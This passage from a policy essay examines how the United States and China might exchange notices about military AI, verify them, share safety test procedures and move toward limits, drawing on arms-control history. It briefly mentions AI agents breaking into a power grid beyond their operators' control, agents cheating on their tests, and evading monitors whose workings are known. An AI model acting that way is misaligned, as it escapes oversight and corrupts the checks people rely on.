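All this assumes that the receiver stays on guard after getting a notice. A sceptic would reply that it won't, and that a rival can therefore use a notice nobody can check to deceive it. Suppose a rival's AI agents break into the computers that run a country's power grid. The rival reports that a test has gone wrong and asks for six hours to shut the agents down. An honest government would send the same message as one that wanted six more hours inside the grid.

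Institutional reluctance to accuse a rival may add to the danger. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is slow to call out violations because it wants to protect negotiations, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Officials who had spent years setting up an AI channel might likewise hesitate to accuse the other side of lying through it. But Washington complained loudly about China's late notice of a missile test in 2026, so this reluctance has limits.

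The objection is strong when the sender of a notice asks the receiver to lower its defences, but much weaker when the sender asks only for a delay in retaliation. The government with intruders in its power grid can disconnect the affected computers at once and still wait a day before deciding whether to strike back. If the notice was false, the government has lost a day, and the rival will have trouble getting anyone to believe its next notice.

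### Declarations without checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to send each other yearly declarations about certain laboratories and activities. They sent 106 in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by mid-August 2025, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The Convention has 189 members, so about four in ten sent nothing even in 2024, the highest of these years.

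The Soviet Union sent declarations from 1987 while it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The declarations gave other governments no way to discover it, and may have helped to conceal it by making secret work look like part of an ordinary defensive programme.

In *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list other weaknesses, including doubts about accuracy, restricted access to many declarations and a lack of analysis. A state has little reason to fear that others will catch a false declaration if hardly anyone reads it.

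Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have not updated their declaration forms since 2011. Asking for more detail might reduce the number of declarations, while asking for less would make each one less useful. The members could not even agree on a programme of work at their annual meeting in December 2025, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

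Even if nobody checks the declarations, filling them in requires a government to find out what its own laboratories are doing, and ministries that rarely talk to each other have to share information. Many governments also know little about AI training and accidents in their own countries, so a yearly form might be worth having for this reason alone.

Notices of military exercises in Europe also began without checks, in 1975. Puscas notes that the Stockholm Document of 1986 made such measures verifiable and that the Vienna Document of 1990 included on-site inspections. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. They could count tanks in a field without learning much about how the Soviet army would fight, but an inspector in a biological laboratory can't as easily check a declaration without learning sensitive information.

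### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) build a general theory around this difficulty in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their mathematical model, one state might secretly arm and another wants to make sure that it doesn't. An agreement has to meet two requirements.

- *Transparency.* The chance of detection must be high enough that cheating doesn't pay.
- *Security.* The checks must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

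States can reach an agreement only if some level of monitoring would deter cheating without revealing more than the inspected state can safely show. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. The obstruction convinced others that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces.

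Coe and Vaynman's theory concerns limits on arms, but they also count voluntary reports as a form of openness, because a rival can infer things from them that the sender didn't mean to disclose. A rival could learn a good deal about a navy's priorities from a list of training runs with five on submarines and none on aircraft.

Some states also have more to lose from openness than others. An inspector may learn little that isn't already public in a country with a free press and privately owned data centres, but would learn more in one whose government conceals much of its economy and internal politics. China would therefore probably reveal more than the United States by opening a commercial data centre to inspectors, though perhaps not by opening a military one.

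In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval can make agreements possible. After an upheaval, states that used to rely on informal understandings choose light monitoring, while states that expected deception risk agreements with intensive verification. The United States and China surely expect deception from each other, so by this argument they would want intensive verification, which is the kind of monitoring that AI makes hardest.

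### Two tests for a technology

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Katzke and Futerman use two tests that Jane Vaynman devised with the political scientist Tristan Volpe. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. If this is difficult, inspectors need to look more closely. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, a close look is likely to expose unrelated secrets.

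| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: states agreed on limits and could check many of them by satellite | Warships: states agreed on limits and checked them from outside |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites, drones: states agreed on hardly any limits |

Military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI because the same model can summarise medical records or intelligence reports. Its military uses are also widespread, from logistics to missile defence. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

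They are more hopeful about checking for a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Such a project would need the very largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian work, and no country's economy would depend on a system that didn't exist yet. The second point is doubtful because, as Gan's model assumes, a laboratory uses the same chips to serve customers, improve its models and do safety research. An inspector checking for superintelligence would therefore be inspecting a commercial business, and possibly a military supplier.

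The tests suggest that a rival could check what a notice says about the size and location of a training run, because both leave physical traces. A model's purpose leaves few such traces, so confirming it would require examining the model or its data, which are what an armed force most wants to hide.

### What neutrons could show

Nuclear arms control sometimes avoided the trade-off by measuring only one thing. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Warheads give off neutrons, so inspectors could hold a detector near a missile and compare the radiation pattern with the one they expected. This let them identify the missile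 without opening it or seeing how the warheads worked.

Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable measurement. The weights of a model that picks targets look much like those of one that sorts parcels. Researchers are trying to work out from the weights what a model will do, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors could instead test the model on sample tasks, but this would reveal its strengths and weaknesses as well as its purpose.

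Even a perfect instrument for inspecting AI models would give results that go out of date sooner than the neutron detector's, because engineers can replace a model as soon as the inspectors leave.

### The means of checking

| Means | Training run | Trial | Accident | Maturity in 2026 | At a secret military site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power use | Whether a large site was busy | Outdoor exercises | Visible damage or movements | In use for large sites | Work from outside |
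| Chip records | Whether the site has enough chips | No | No | Good for some owners, poor for others | End at the gate |
| Inspection | Number of chips, so the largest possible run | Vehicles but not their software | Wreckage | Routine for nuclear sites, untried between states for AI | Possible only from the fence |
| Workload checks | Size and perhaps kind of computation | Declared simulations, in principle | Computer logs, in principle | Mostly research | Ruled out for now |
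| Whistleblowers | By luck | By luck | By luck | Established in companies | Telling a rival is a crime |
| Intelligence | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Mature but patchy | Works, but is hard to make public |

**Satellites and power use.** Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier training example, these chips would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations. A state trying to hide a large run at a single small site would therefore need longer to finish it.

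Power use can show whether a site was busy on the declared dates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that power use might also distinguish developing a model from its everyday use. But a site whose power use matches its declaration could still be training almost any model.

Chip records could at least show whether the site named in a notice has enough chips for the declared run. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings that house only 15% of the total. It looked only for large, visible sites, so a more thorough search would find more. New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them or their essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it technically feasible to track every new chip from the factory to the data centre, and see existing hidden capacity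 as the weakest point in any scheme. Once chips go to a classified site, the state receiving the notice would have to rely on its spies.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how inspectors could count chips by their unique identifiers, look for tampering, and compare a site's expected power use with its actual use. These checks would set a firm upper limit on the size of a training run, since a given number of chips can do only so much computation in a month.

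No armed force will let a rival's inspectors walk around a classified data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows for different methods at sites that matter for national security, and notes that measuring power, heat and network traffic from outside can give some clues. Two hostile armed forces might conceivably accept meters outside their sites. Even a right to inspect inside might go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

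In a workload check, a developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. A checker then picks one interval, repeats that part of the training on trusted computers and compares the result with the next saved copy. If they match, the developer probably ran the computation it declared. But the checker needs the code, the data and the model. Engineers are working on ways to run the check inside a sealed system that reveals only whether the results match, though both sides would have to trust that system.

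Baker thought in 2023 that, with substantial preparation, checking large training runs would pose no worse problems than those nuclear arms control had overcome. Much of that preparation still has to be done. Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research and warns that some are not yet ready to use.

Small trials may remain impossible to verify, whatever tools engineers invent. Scher cites a finding that developers created about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every cluster of that size. A trial of a decision aid needs no more equipment than that, so a state notified of one would usually have to take the notice on trust.

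**Whistleblowers.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for secret AI projects, perhaps with asylum for the informant's family. This could work for engineers who report a company to their own government. But an officer who told a rival about a secret military project would be committing espionage, and no government will agree to protect people who betray it. Such people do come forward, but a rival can't plan on it. The United Nations learned about much of Iraq's hidden biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law fled the country over a family quarrel.

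**Intelligence.** Spies, intercepted messages and satellites are the only means that regularly uncover secret military programmes. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar equipment, and an agreement on AI notices could copy that rule without requiring either side to admit inspectors. Intelligence is less useful for settling disputes. A government that finds its rival has lied may keep quiet to protect its source, and if it makes the accusation without showing the evidence, the rival can deny it.

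A state can check a rival's notice of a cross-border accident more easily than its declaration of a training run, because much of the evidence is on the receiving state's own territory. If the rival's agent breaks into its computers, the receiver can compare the times and methods in the notice with its own records. If the sender promises to stop the agent at two o'clock, the receiver can see whether the intrusion ends then. An intrusion that ended on time would show that the sender controlled the agent by two o'clock, but not that the agent had been out of its control before. To learn that, the receiver would need the sender's internal records. METR's investigators read OpenAI's records of the July break-in because the company invited them, and an armed force would be unlikely to invite its rival to do the same.

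### What silence is worth

If a rival has promised to report serious accidents and reports none, either it has had none or it is hiding at least one. A simple calculation shows how far its silence can reassure other states.

Suppose a rival has a 10% chance each year of one serious accident with military AI. It reports 60% of its accidents, and the receiving state discovers half of the others. Out of 1,000 such years, 100 have an accident. The rival reports 60 of these and the receiving state discovers 20, which leaves 20 that it never hears about. It also hears of no accident in the 900 years without one. So when the receiving state hears of no accident in a given year, the chance that one happened is 20 in 920, or about 2%. If the rival reported nothing, that chance would be 50 in 950, or about 5%.

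So even unreliable reporting cuts the uncertainty by more than half. But this result is for a rival that is equally likely to report accidents that would come to light anyway and those that wouldn't. A calculating government would mostly report the accidents it expected others to discover. The last column of the table shows the case where the 60 accidents it reports include all 50 that the receiver would have found.

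| In 1,000 years | No reporting | Reports any accident equally often | Reports what would come out anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reported | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Unreported, but discovered by the receiver | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Never known | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Quiet years | 950 | 920 | 940 |
| Chance that a quiet year conceals an accident | 5.3% | 2.2% | 4.3% |

The calculating rival sends just as many reports, but the receiver can infer much less from its silence. The calculating rival also looks more honest. A natural way to test a rival is to take the accidents that the receiver has evidence of from its own sources and count how many the rival reported. The rival in the middle column would have reported 60% and the calculating one all of them.

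A better test is the share of the rival's reports that describe accidents the receiver's own agencies had not detected. That share is half in the middle column but only one in six in the last.

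## Sharing safety methods with a rival

A government can check a rival's safety method by trying it, whereas it can seldom check a rival's account of a secret accident. States have sometimes helped rivals with such methods because an accident with another state's nuclear weapon could start a war that involves them too. The best-known example is the *permissive action link*, a coded lock that stops people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization.

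### Locks on nuclear weapons

In 1960 the American physicist Harold Agnew toured NATO air bases in Europe with a group from Congress. At one base they found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a lone American soldier. Agnew took the problem to engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, who were already experimenting with locks. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

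The lock interrupts the circuit that arms the weapon. A crew needs a code to close the circuit, and higher command releases the code only when it authorises the weapon's use. Early locks were fairly simple, but later ones disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses, and engineers bury them deep in the warhead so a thief cannot easily bypass them. A lock does not protect against a fire or a plane crash. To guard against those accidents, designers aim for *one-point safety*, which means an accidental detonation of the ordinary explosive at any single point will not cause a significant nuclear explosion.

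The Kennedy administration wanted Moscow to put locks on its nuclear weapons too, because a rogue Soviet officer was as dangerous to Americans as a rogue American one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The United States shared the idea with the Soviets but not the circuit diagrams. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets. It is unclear how much the American explanation influenced the Soviet Union's own locks.

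In the early 1980s Agnew, by then a private citizen running the company General Atomics, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur and brought back a Chinese request for lock technology. Officials at the US Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Their legal argument looks weak, because the treaty bars help with making weapons only for states that don't count as nuclear powers, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, and by 1994 he and his colleagues suspected that Russia might have helped China instead.

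Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 but does not count as a nuclear power under the treaty, so the legal obstacle was more serious. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States paid for equipment and training to guard Pakistan's weapons, but it did not share the locks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that American officials also feared firmer control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. A government that stores its warheads apart from its missiles because it worries about rogue officers might put the two together once it had locks. Pakistanis, for their part, worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons.

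The United States cooperated most extensively with Russia. After the Soviet Union collapsed, scientists from the American weapons laboratories began working directly with their Russian counterparts. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Under a separate programme, the United States supplied armoured blankets to protect Russian warheads in transit and helped improve the railway cars that carried them.

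### Why some transfers succeeded

*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares these cases and explains them by how complex the technology is. A state can share a simple device by describing the principle. With a complex one, the recipient's engineers need practical knowledge that is hard to write down, and conversations about it may touch on how the weapon works. Such a transfer needs scientists who already know and trust each other.

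| Recipient | Technology | Ties between scientists | Did the United States share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Simple | Limited | Yes, the general idea |
| Russia, from 1994 | Complex | Close | Yes |
| China, 1990s | Complex | Weaker | No |
| Pakistan, around 2000 | Complex | Hardly any | No, only help with guarding weapons |

The theory fits all four cases, but Hecker's account suggests that ties between scientists were not enough in the Chinese case. Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb, visited Los Alamos in 1988, and Americans toured Lop Nur in 1990. When Hecker led a delegation to China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994, the hosts were particularly interested in making warheads safer by design. The Americans had already concluded that Chinese warheads probably lacked one-point safety.

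The State Department confined the exchange with China to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Its main achievement was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of how to guard and account for such materials. Hecker, who had wanted a much freer programme, blames the bureaucracy for these limits. But the officials were worried about Chinese espionage and Chinese links to Pakistan's nuclear programme, and both worries were reasonable. Perhaps trust between governments came first, and American scientists got close to the Russians because Washington no longer treated Russia as its main enemy, but four cases are too few to tell.

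Hecker's visit also shows how hard it can be to separate safety from capability. The Chinese scientists said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. That same week, China carried out a test which, according to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, demonstrated the principles of a more advanced warhead and helped China build missiles with several warheads each. Another test, in July 1996, did demonstrate an explosive that is less likely to go off by accident.

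### A more reliable weapon

The main difficulty with sharing AI safety methods is that making military AI more reliable usually makes it a better weapon, whereas adding a lock to a bomb doesn't improve the bomb's performance.

Suppose a rival's patrol boats carry a model that recognises 75% of warships and mistakes 1 in 100 fishing boats for a warship. The United States shares a method that makes the model more accurate. The rival could use the improvement to mistake only about 1 in 400 fishing boats while still recognising 75% of warships, or to recognise 88% of warships while still mistaking 1 in 100 fishing boats. (The figures are invented, and assume the model gives each vessel a score and the scores follow bell curves.) The two settings differ only in the score at which a patrol boat treats a vessel as a warship, so the rival could choose the safer setting in peacetime and change it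 on the first day of a war.

In the 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre consider international standards for testing military AI, which nobody could enforce or verify but which would give states a common idea of what adequate testing involves. They also suggest joint civilian research on AI safety, on the model of the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz mission, when American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. They expect the benefits and drawbacks of standards to be fairly small. The largest drawback would be that, if the standards worked, an adversary would test its systems better and so field better ones. They leave open whether a reliable enemy weapon is worse than an accident-prone one.

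One way to weigh this is to say that sharing a method pays when

*a* × *C* > *w* × *D*.

Here *a* is the fall in the yearly chance of a serious accident, *C* is the harm an accident would do to the state sharing the method, *w* is the yearly chance of war, and *D* is the extra harm the rival's improved weapons would do in that war. If sharing cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point and an accident would do 100 units of harm, the expected gain, *aC*, is 1. If the chance of war is 2% and the improved weapons would do 30 more units of harm, the expected loss, *wD*, is 0.6, so the state is better off sharing.

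But the rival may respond by deploying more of these weapons. If that halves the reduction in accidents, the gain falls to 0.5 and sharing is no longer worthwhile. RAND makes this objection about China, warning that "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". This is the American counterpart of China's complaint about hotlines, but it seems stronger for safety methods because an armed force has good reason to hold back a weapon it can't rely on.

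### Three things a state might share

A state can share a test procedure with a rival and give away very little military advantage. For example, two navies might agree that an armed patrol boat must go through 3,000 varied encounters with harmless vessels, most of them simulated, without firing on any. If the boat's real chance of firing wrongly were 1 in 1,000 per encounter, it would pass only about 5% of the time (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times). Any statistician can work this out, so agreeing on the rule reveals nothing about either navy's boats. The test also measures only mistakes that endanger other people in peacetime, and a rival could pass it by making its boats more cautious and somewhat less effective.

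Sharing a testing procedure reveals much more if the test itself is included. RAND points out that tasks for measuring how well a model can attack networks could also help train it to attack them. Bucknall and colleagues add that the techniques testers use to draw out everything a model can do can also improve it directly. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks. Two rivals could therefore agree on how many tests to run, under what conditions, and who must approve the result, without sharing their hacking tasks.

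**A list of known failures** mostly exposes the sender's own weaknesses. If a navy admits that its model cannot recognise warships in fog, its rival will know when to attack. No armed force should share such a list for a weapon in service, and few would. Failures common to most advanced models expose less about the sender, especially once they are public. China learns little of military value from hearing that agents may cheat on their tests, because OpenAI and METR have already published a detailed example. The same is true of the chatbot error behind the cargo ship incident, which CNN has reported.

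China may have useful experience to offer in return. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, and suggested that the United States could learn from how these systems worked.

**A method for keeping a model under control** could give away the most. Developers often train models by having people rate their answers and rewarding the answers that score well. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can equally teach it to follow any order its owner gives. A method that stops an agent from straying from its target would also make it a better cyber weapon. RAND adds that research into how models work internally, which scientists pursue mainly for safety, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs.

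The benefit could also be the largest. If a rival lost control of a very capable model, the damage might spread beyond its borders and harm the state that had withheld the safety method. But nobody has a fully reliable method to share. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing approaches offered limited guarantees, and the break-in at Hugging Face the following year supported their conclusion.

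Sharing safeguards that sit outside the model reveals less than sharing training methods. A circuit that keeps a drone's weapon unarmed until someone enters a code would be much like the original nuclear lock, because it is simple to explain and doesn't improve the drone's aim. Isolated test networks and emergency switches are similar. Bucknall and colleagues also think rivals could develop common standards for protecting a model's weights from theft while each builds its own protection. The details of a monitoring system should stay secret, however, because an attacker who knew what it detects could evade it.

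### What the two governments might exchange

The exchange with China that Scott Bessent described in his November 2026 speech would cover "best practices" for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times reported. "Best practices" could mean anything from a list of required approvals to the tasks in a hacking test.

Washington clearly intends to share safety practices but not capabilities. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), and KJZZ reported that Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve safety talks with China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety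 talks*. If so, losing that lead might end an offer to share testing methods.

In July, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander proposed for Brookings a modest exchange between experts. It would cover ways to test for and reduce a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would adopt what it found useful, an approach Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action.

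This avoids much of the verification problem. If China adopts an American test because it wants its own models to work, the United States doesn't need inspectors to make sure China keeps using it. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda and would not press China to stop releasing its models openly. They do want the two sides to discuss how to secure open models, since anyone who downloads one can modify it and weaken its safeguards.

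The Brookings agenda includes methods for aligning models with their users' intentions and for controlling them, but hardly discusses what these might reveal, which is its weak point. RAND prefers to discuss non-technical matters, such as how to manage risk, which abilities should cause alarm and how to run a safety institute. Bucknall and colleagues favour shared protocols and research on verification over joint work on evaluations. The safest place to start would be the test procedures in the Brookings agenda, without the tasks or the techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

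### Theft and secrecy

Many Americans will object that China already takes too much from the US. According to The Straits Times, on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. The companies allegedly used *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. China called the accusation groundless.

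Distilling a model requires a large number of its answers, and a written test procedure contains none. Joint testing would be riskier if it let Chinese officials query an unreleased American model. The accusation is therefore a good reason to refuse access to models, but not to refuse to discuss how many tests a model should pass.

Suspicion of spying could still end the exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China had obtained details of an advanced American warhead, and suspicion fell on the American laboratories. The congressional investigation that followed, which produced the Cox Report, ended the exchange in 1999, although by then it dealt mainly with protecting nuclear materials. The two countries later resumed cooperation and opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing, but official engagement has lapsed again,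 according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

Another objection is that even a short delay in China's progress may be valuable. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American methods anyway, but argues that a lead of a few months could matter if AI progress became much faster. Progress has become much faster, which strengthens the argument for keeping control methods secret. That argument hardly applies to general testing rules, many of which are already public. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that American and Chinese scientists write more research papers together than scientists from any other two countries.

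China has reasons for suspicion too. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state could hide a backdoor in tools the two sides develop together, much as Pakistanis feared a hidden switch in American locks. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce this risk. A written procedure is less risky because engineers can read every line and write their own software.

Governments may also have little to share. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told The Straits Times that the private sector was missing from the plans for an alert system. Its absence would matter even more for an exchange of methods, because companies develop most of the techniques for controlling the best models and have commercial reasons to keep them secret. Bessent can't explain a control method that only a company's engineers understand, though he can promise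 to share how the US government tests models.

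## Whether communication can last without limits

Two states could exchange notices, staff a hotline and share test procedures for years while each kept building whatever AI it wanted. People who favour communication disagree about whether the states should also agree to limits on what they build.

### Enough, a first step or a substitute

In a Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue that communication is enough for now. They think the United States and China should talk without aiming for a treaty or even shared norms, although red lines might follow once the two sides trust each other more. Their model is the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control of nuclear weapons. Each government already wanted that control for its own reasons, so the diplomats only had to negotiate when and how to announce it.

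Some governments have taken similar positions on autonomous weapons. According to Puscas, Britain argued in 2023 that a treaty could not replace confidence-building measures, and that states would need such measures to implement any treaty. The United States told a UN conference in 2021 that it preferred a non-binding text, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

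Others see communication as a first step. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests that American and Chinese agencies begin by naming emergency contact points, which could grow into a fuller system for handling crises (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao looks further ahead to agreed bans on some military uses of AI, restraint in the arms race and eventually binding rules. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, wants the present talks to aim for agreements that put "some constraints" on China's development of AI and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

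Many states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons fear that communication will take its place. The Non-Aligned Movement (2022), a group of mostly developing countries, said at the UN talks that codes of conduct and confidence-building measures cannot replace a binding agreement. Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) adds that nobody can verify states' reviews of their own weapons.

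In 2025 Pakistan suggested that a UN commission write guidelines on confidence-building measures for military AI. In the debate on weapons in space, it has also accepted that voluntary measures sometimes lead to binding ones. But it objects to making such measures a condition for starting work on a treaty. A government that has signed a code can tell its critics that it has acted and that the treaty can wait until everyone sees how the code works.

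History can help settle whether communication is a first step toward limits, a substitute for them, or enough on its own. If it is a first step, limits should eventually follow, and if it is a substitute, states should become less willing to negotiate them. It can be enough only if it continues without limits to support it.

### What a group of states preferred

In late May 2024, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research brought together diplomats from all the UN's regional groups to discuss confidence-building measures for AI. In two separate votes, they scored ten measures, some of which came in two versions, on acceptability (whether a measure was politically feasible) and impact (how much good it would do). Scores ran from 1 (none) to 4 (high). The table gives the averages that Puscas reports for some of the measures.

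| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Promise publicly to write a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular talks between armed forces on situations that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on unacceptable risks and principles for particular uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
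| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Set up a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The measure the diplomats found most acceptable was one that a state can carry out alone with almost no sacrifice. The measure they expected to have the most impact was the closest to a limit, since it could include promises not to use AI in certain high-risk areas. This fits the fear that governments will choose whatever constrains them least. But the diplomats also gave talks between armed forces good scores for both acceptability and expected impact, so they did not think that only limits would do much good.

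The code of conduct may have lost support because of the dispute over substitutes for a treaty. Puscas suggests that some states liked the idea but worried that promoting it would weaken their case for a treaty.

Little more can be concluded from these numbers. Puscas presents them as an illustration of one consultation and warns that a larger group might have voted differently. Most of the averages are also close together. If 20 diplomats had voted, one diplomat changing a score from 1 to 4 would have moved the average by 0.15, enough to change the order of several rows. The published averages don't show how the United States, China or Russia would vote, though their views matter most for a channel between rivals. The list also didn't include notice of training runs, trials or accidents, though some participants suggested reporting incidents or signalling when a system behaves unexpectedly.

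### From notice to force limits in Europe

Europe's experience is the best argument for communication as a first step. In 1975 the states that signed the Helsinki Final Act agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. On Soviet territory, this rule applied only within 250 kilometres of the European borders. No state had a right to check compliance. Darilek (1998) writes that neither superpower really welcomed these measures. Neutral and non-aligned European states pushed for the measures because the two alliances had shut them out of separate talks in Vienna on reducing forces. Many non-aligned states now distrust such measures, but those agreed in 1975 gave Europe's smaller countries a say in their own security.

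For the next decade, notification did not lead to limits. The talks on reducing forces began in 1973 and ended in 1989 without an agreement.

The Stockholm Document of 1986 was much stricter than the Helsinki rules. It lowered the threshold for notice to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice period to 42 days, extended the rules eastwards to the Urals and gave states a right to inspect each other's exercises. In March 1989 new talks on force limits opened in Vienna alongside talks on further confidence-building measures, according to CVCE, a research centre on European history. Each set of talks produced an agreement in November 1990.

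- The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* capped the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters of 22 states. They went on to destroy or convert more than 50,000 of them.
- The *Vienna Document* did not cap anything. States had to give each other yearly information on their forces, equipment and budgets, announce large exercises and accept up to three inspections a year, according to the OSCE, the security organisation that now oversees it.

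Lundin argues that the confidence-building measures helped prepare the way for both conventional and nuclear disarmament. The order of events gives this some support. The Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors at its exercises in September 1986. Its officers knew from experience that an inspection need not be a disaster by the time the country signed a treaty, 15 months later, that let inspectors into its missile bases.

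But Mikhail Gorbachev explains more of the move from notices to limits. He came to power in 1985, wanted to spend less on the armed forces and was willing to accept both inspectors and limits. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. Without him, the notices would probably have continued as they had since 1975. The notices may have made the limits easier to draft and check once a Soviet leader wanted them.

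Even if the notices deserve more credit than this, moving from voluntary notice to limits on military forces took 15 years. If the channel agreed in September 2026 led to limits on AI at the same pace, they would arrive in 2041.

### What outlived what

Russia suspended the treaty on conventional forces in December 2007 and formally left it in 2023. The Vienna Document remained in use, and states updated it in 2011. They have been unable to update it since 2016, and the German Federal Foreign Office blames Russia for this. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*, many states stopped hosting inspections from 2020, citing COVID-19, but continued to exchange data electronically.

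In 2021 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia about military activity near its borders. Russia ignored the request and insisted it was not obliged to explain, according to the news site Mamul.am. Early in 2022 Russia announced it would no longer accept inspections, and in February it invaded. It provided no data on its forces for 2023, though 50 other countries did. EU and NATO members have also reduced contact, under a policy that limits direct communication with Russia and Belarus and rules out inspections there (Graef 2025).

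Notice and inspection in Europe lasted about 14 years longer than the force limits but did not survive a war between members. This record is better than it may seem, because confidence-building measures are supposed to prevent wars that nobody wants, and Russia invaded on purpose. Russia's refusal to answer Ukraine was also a warning.

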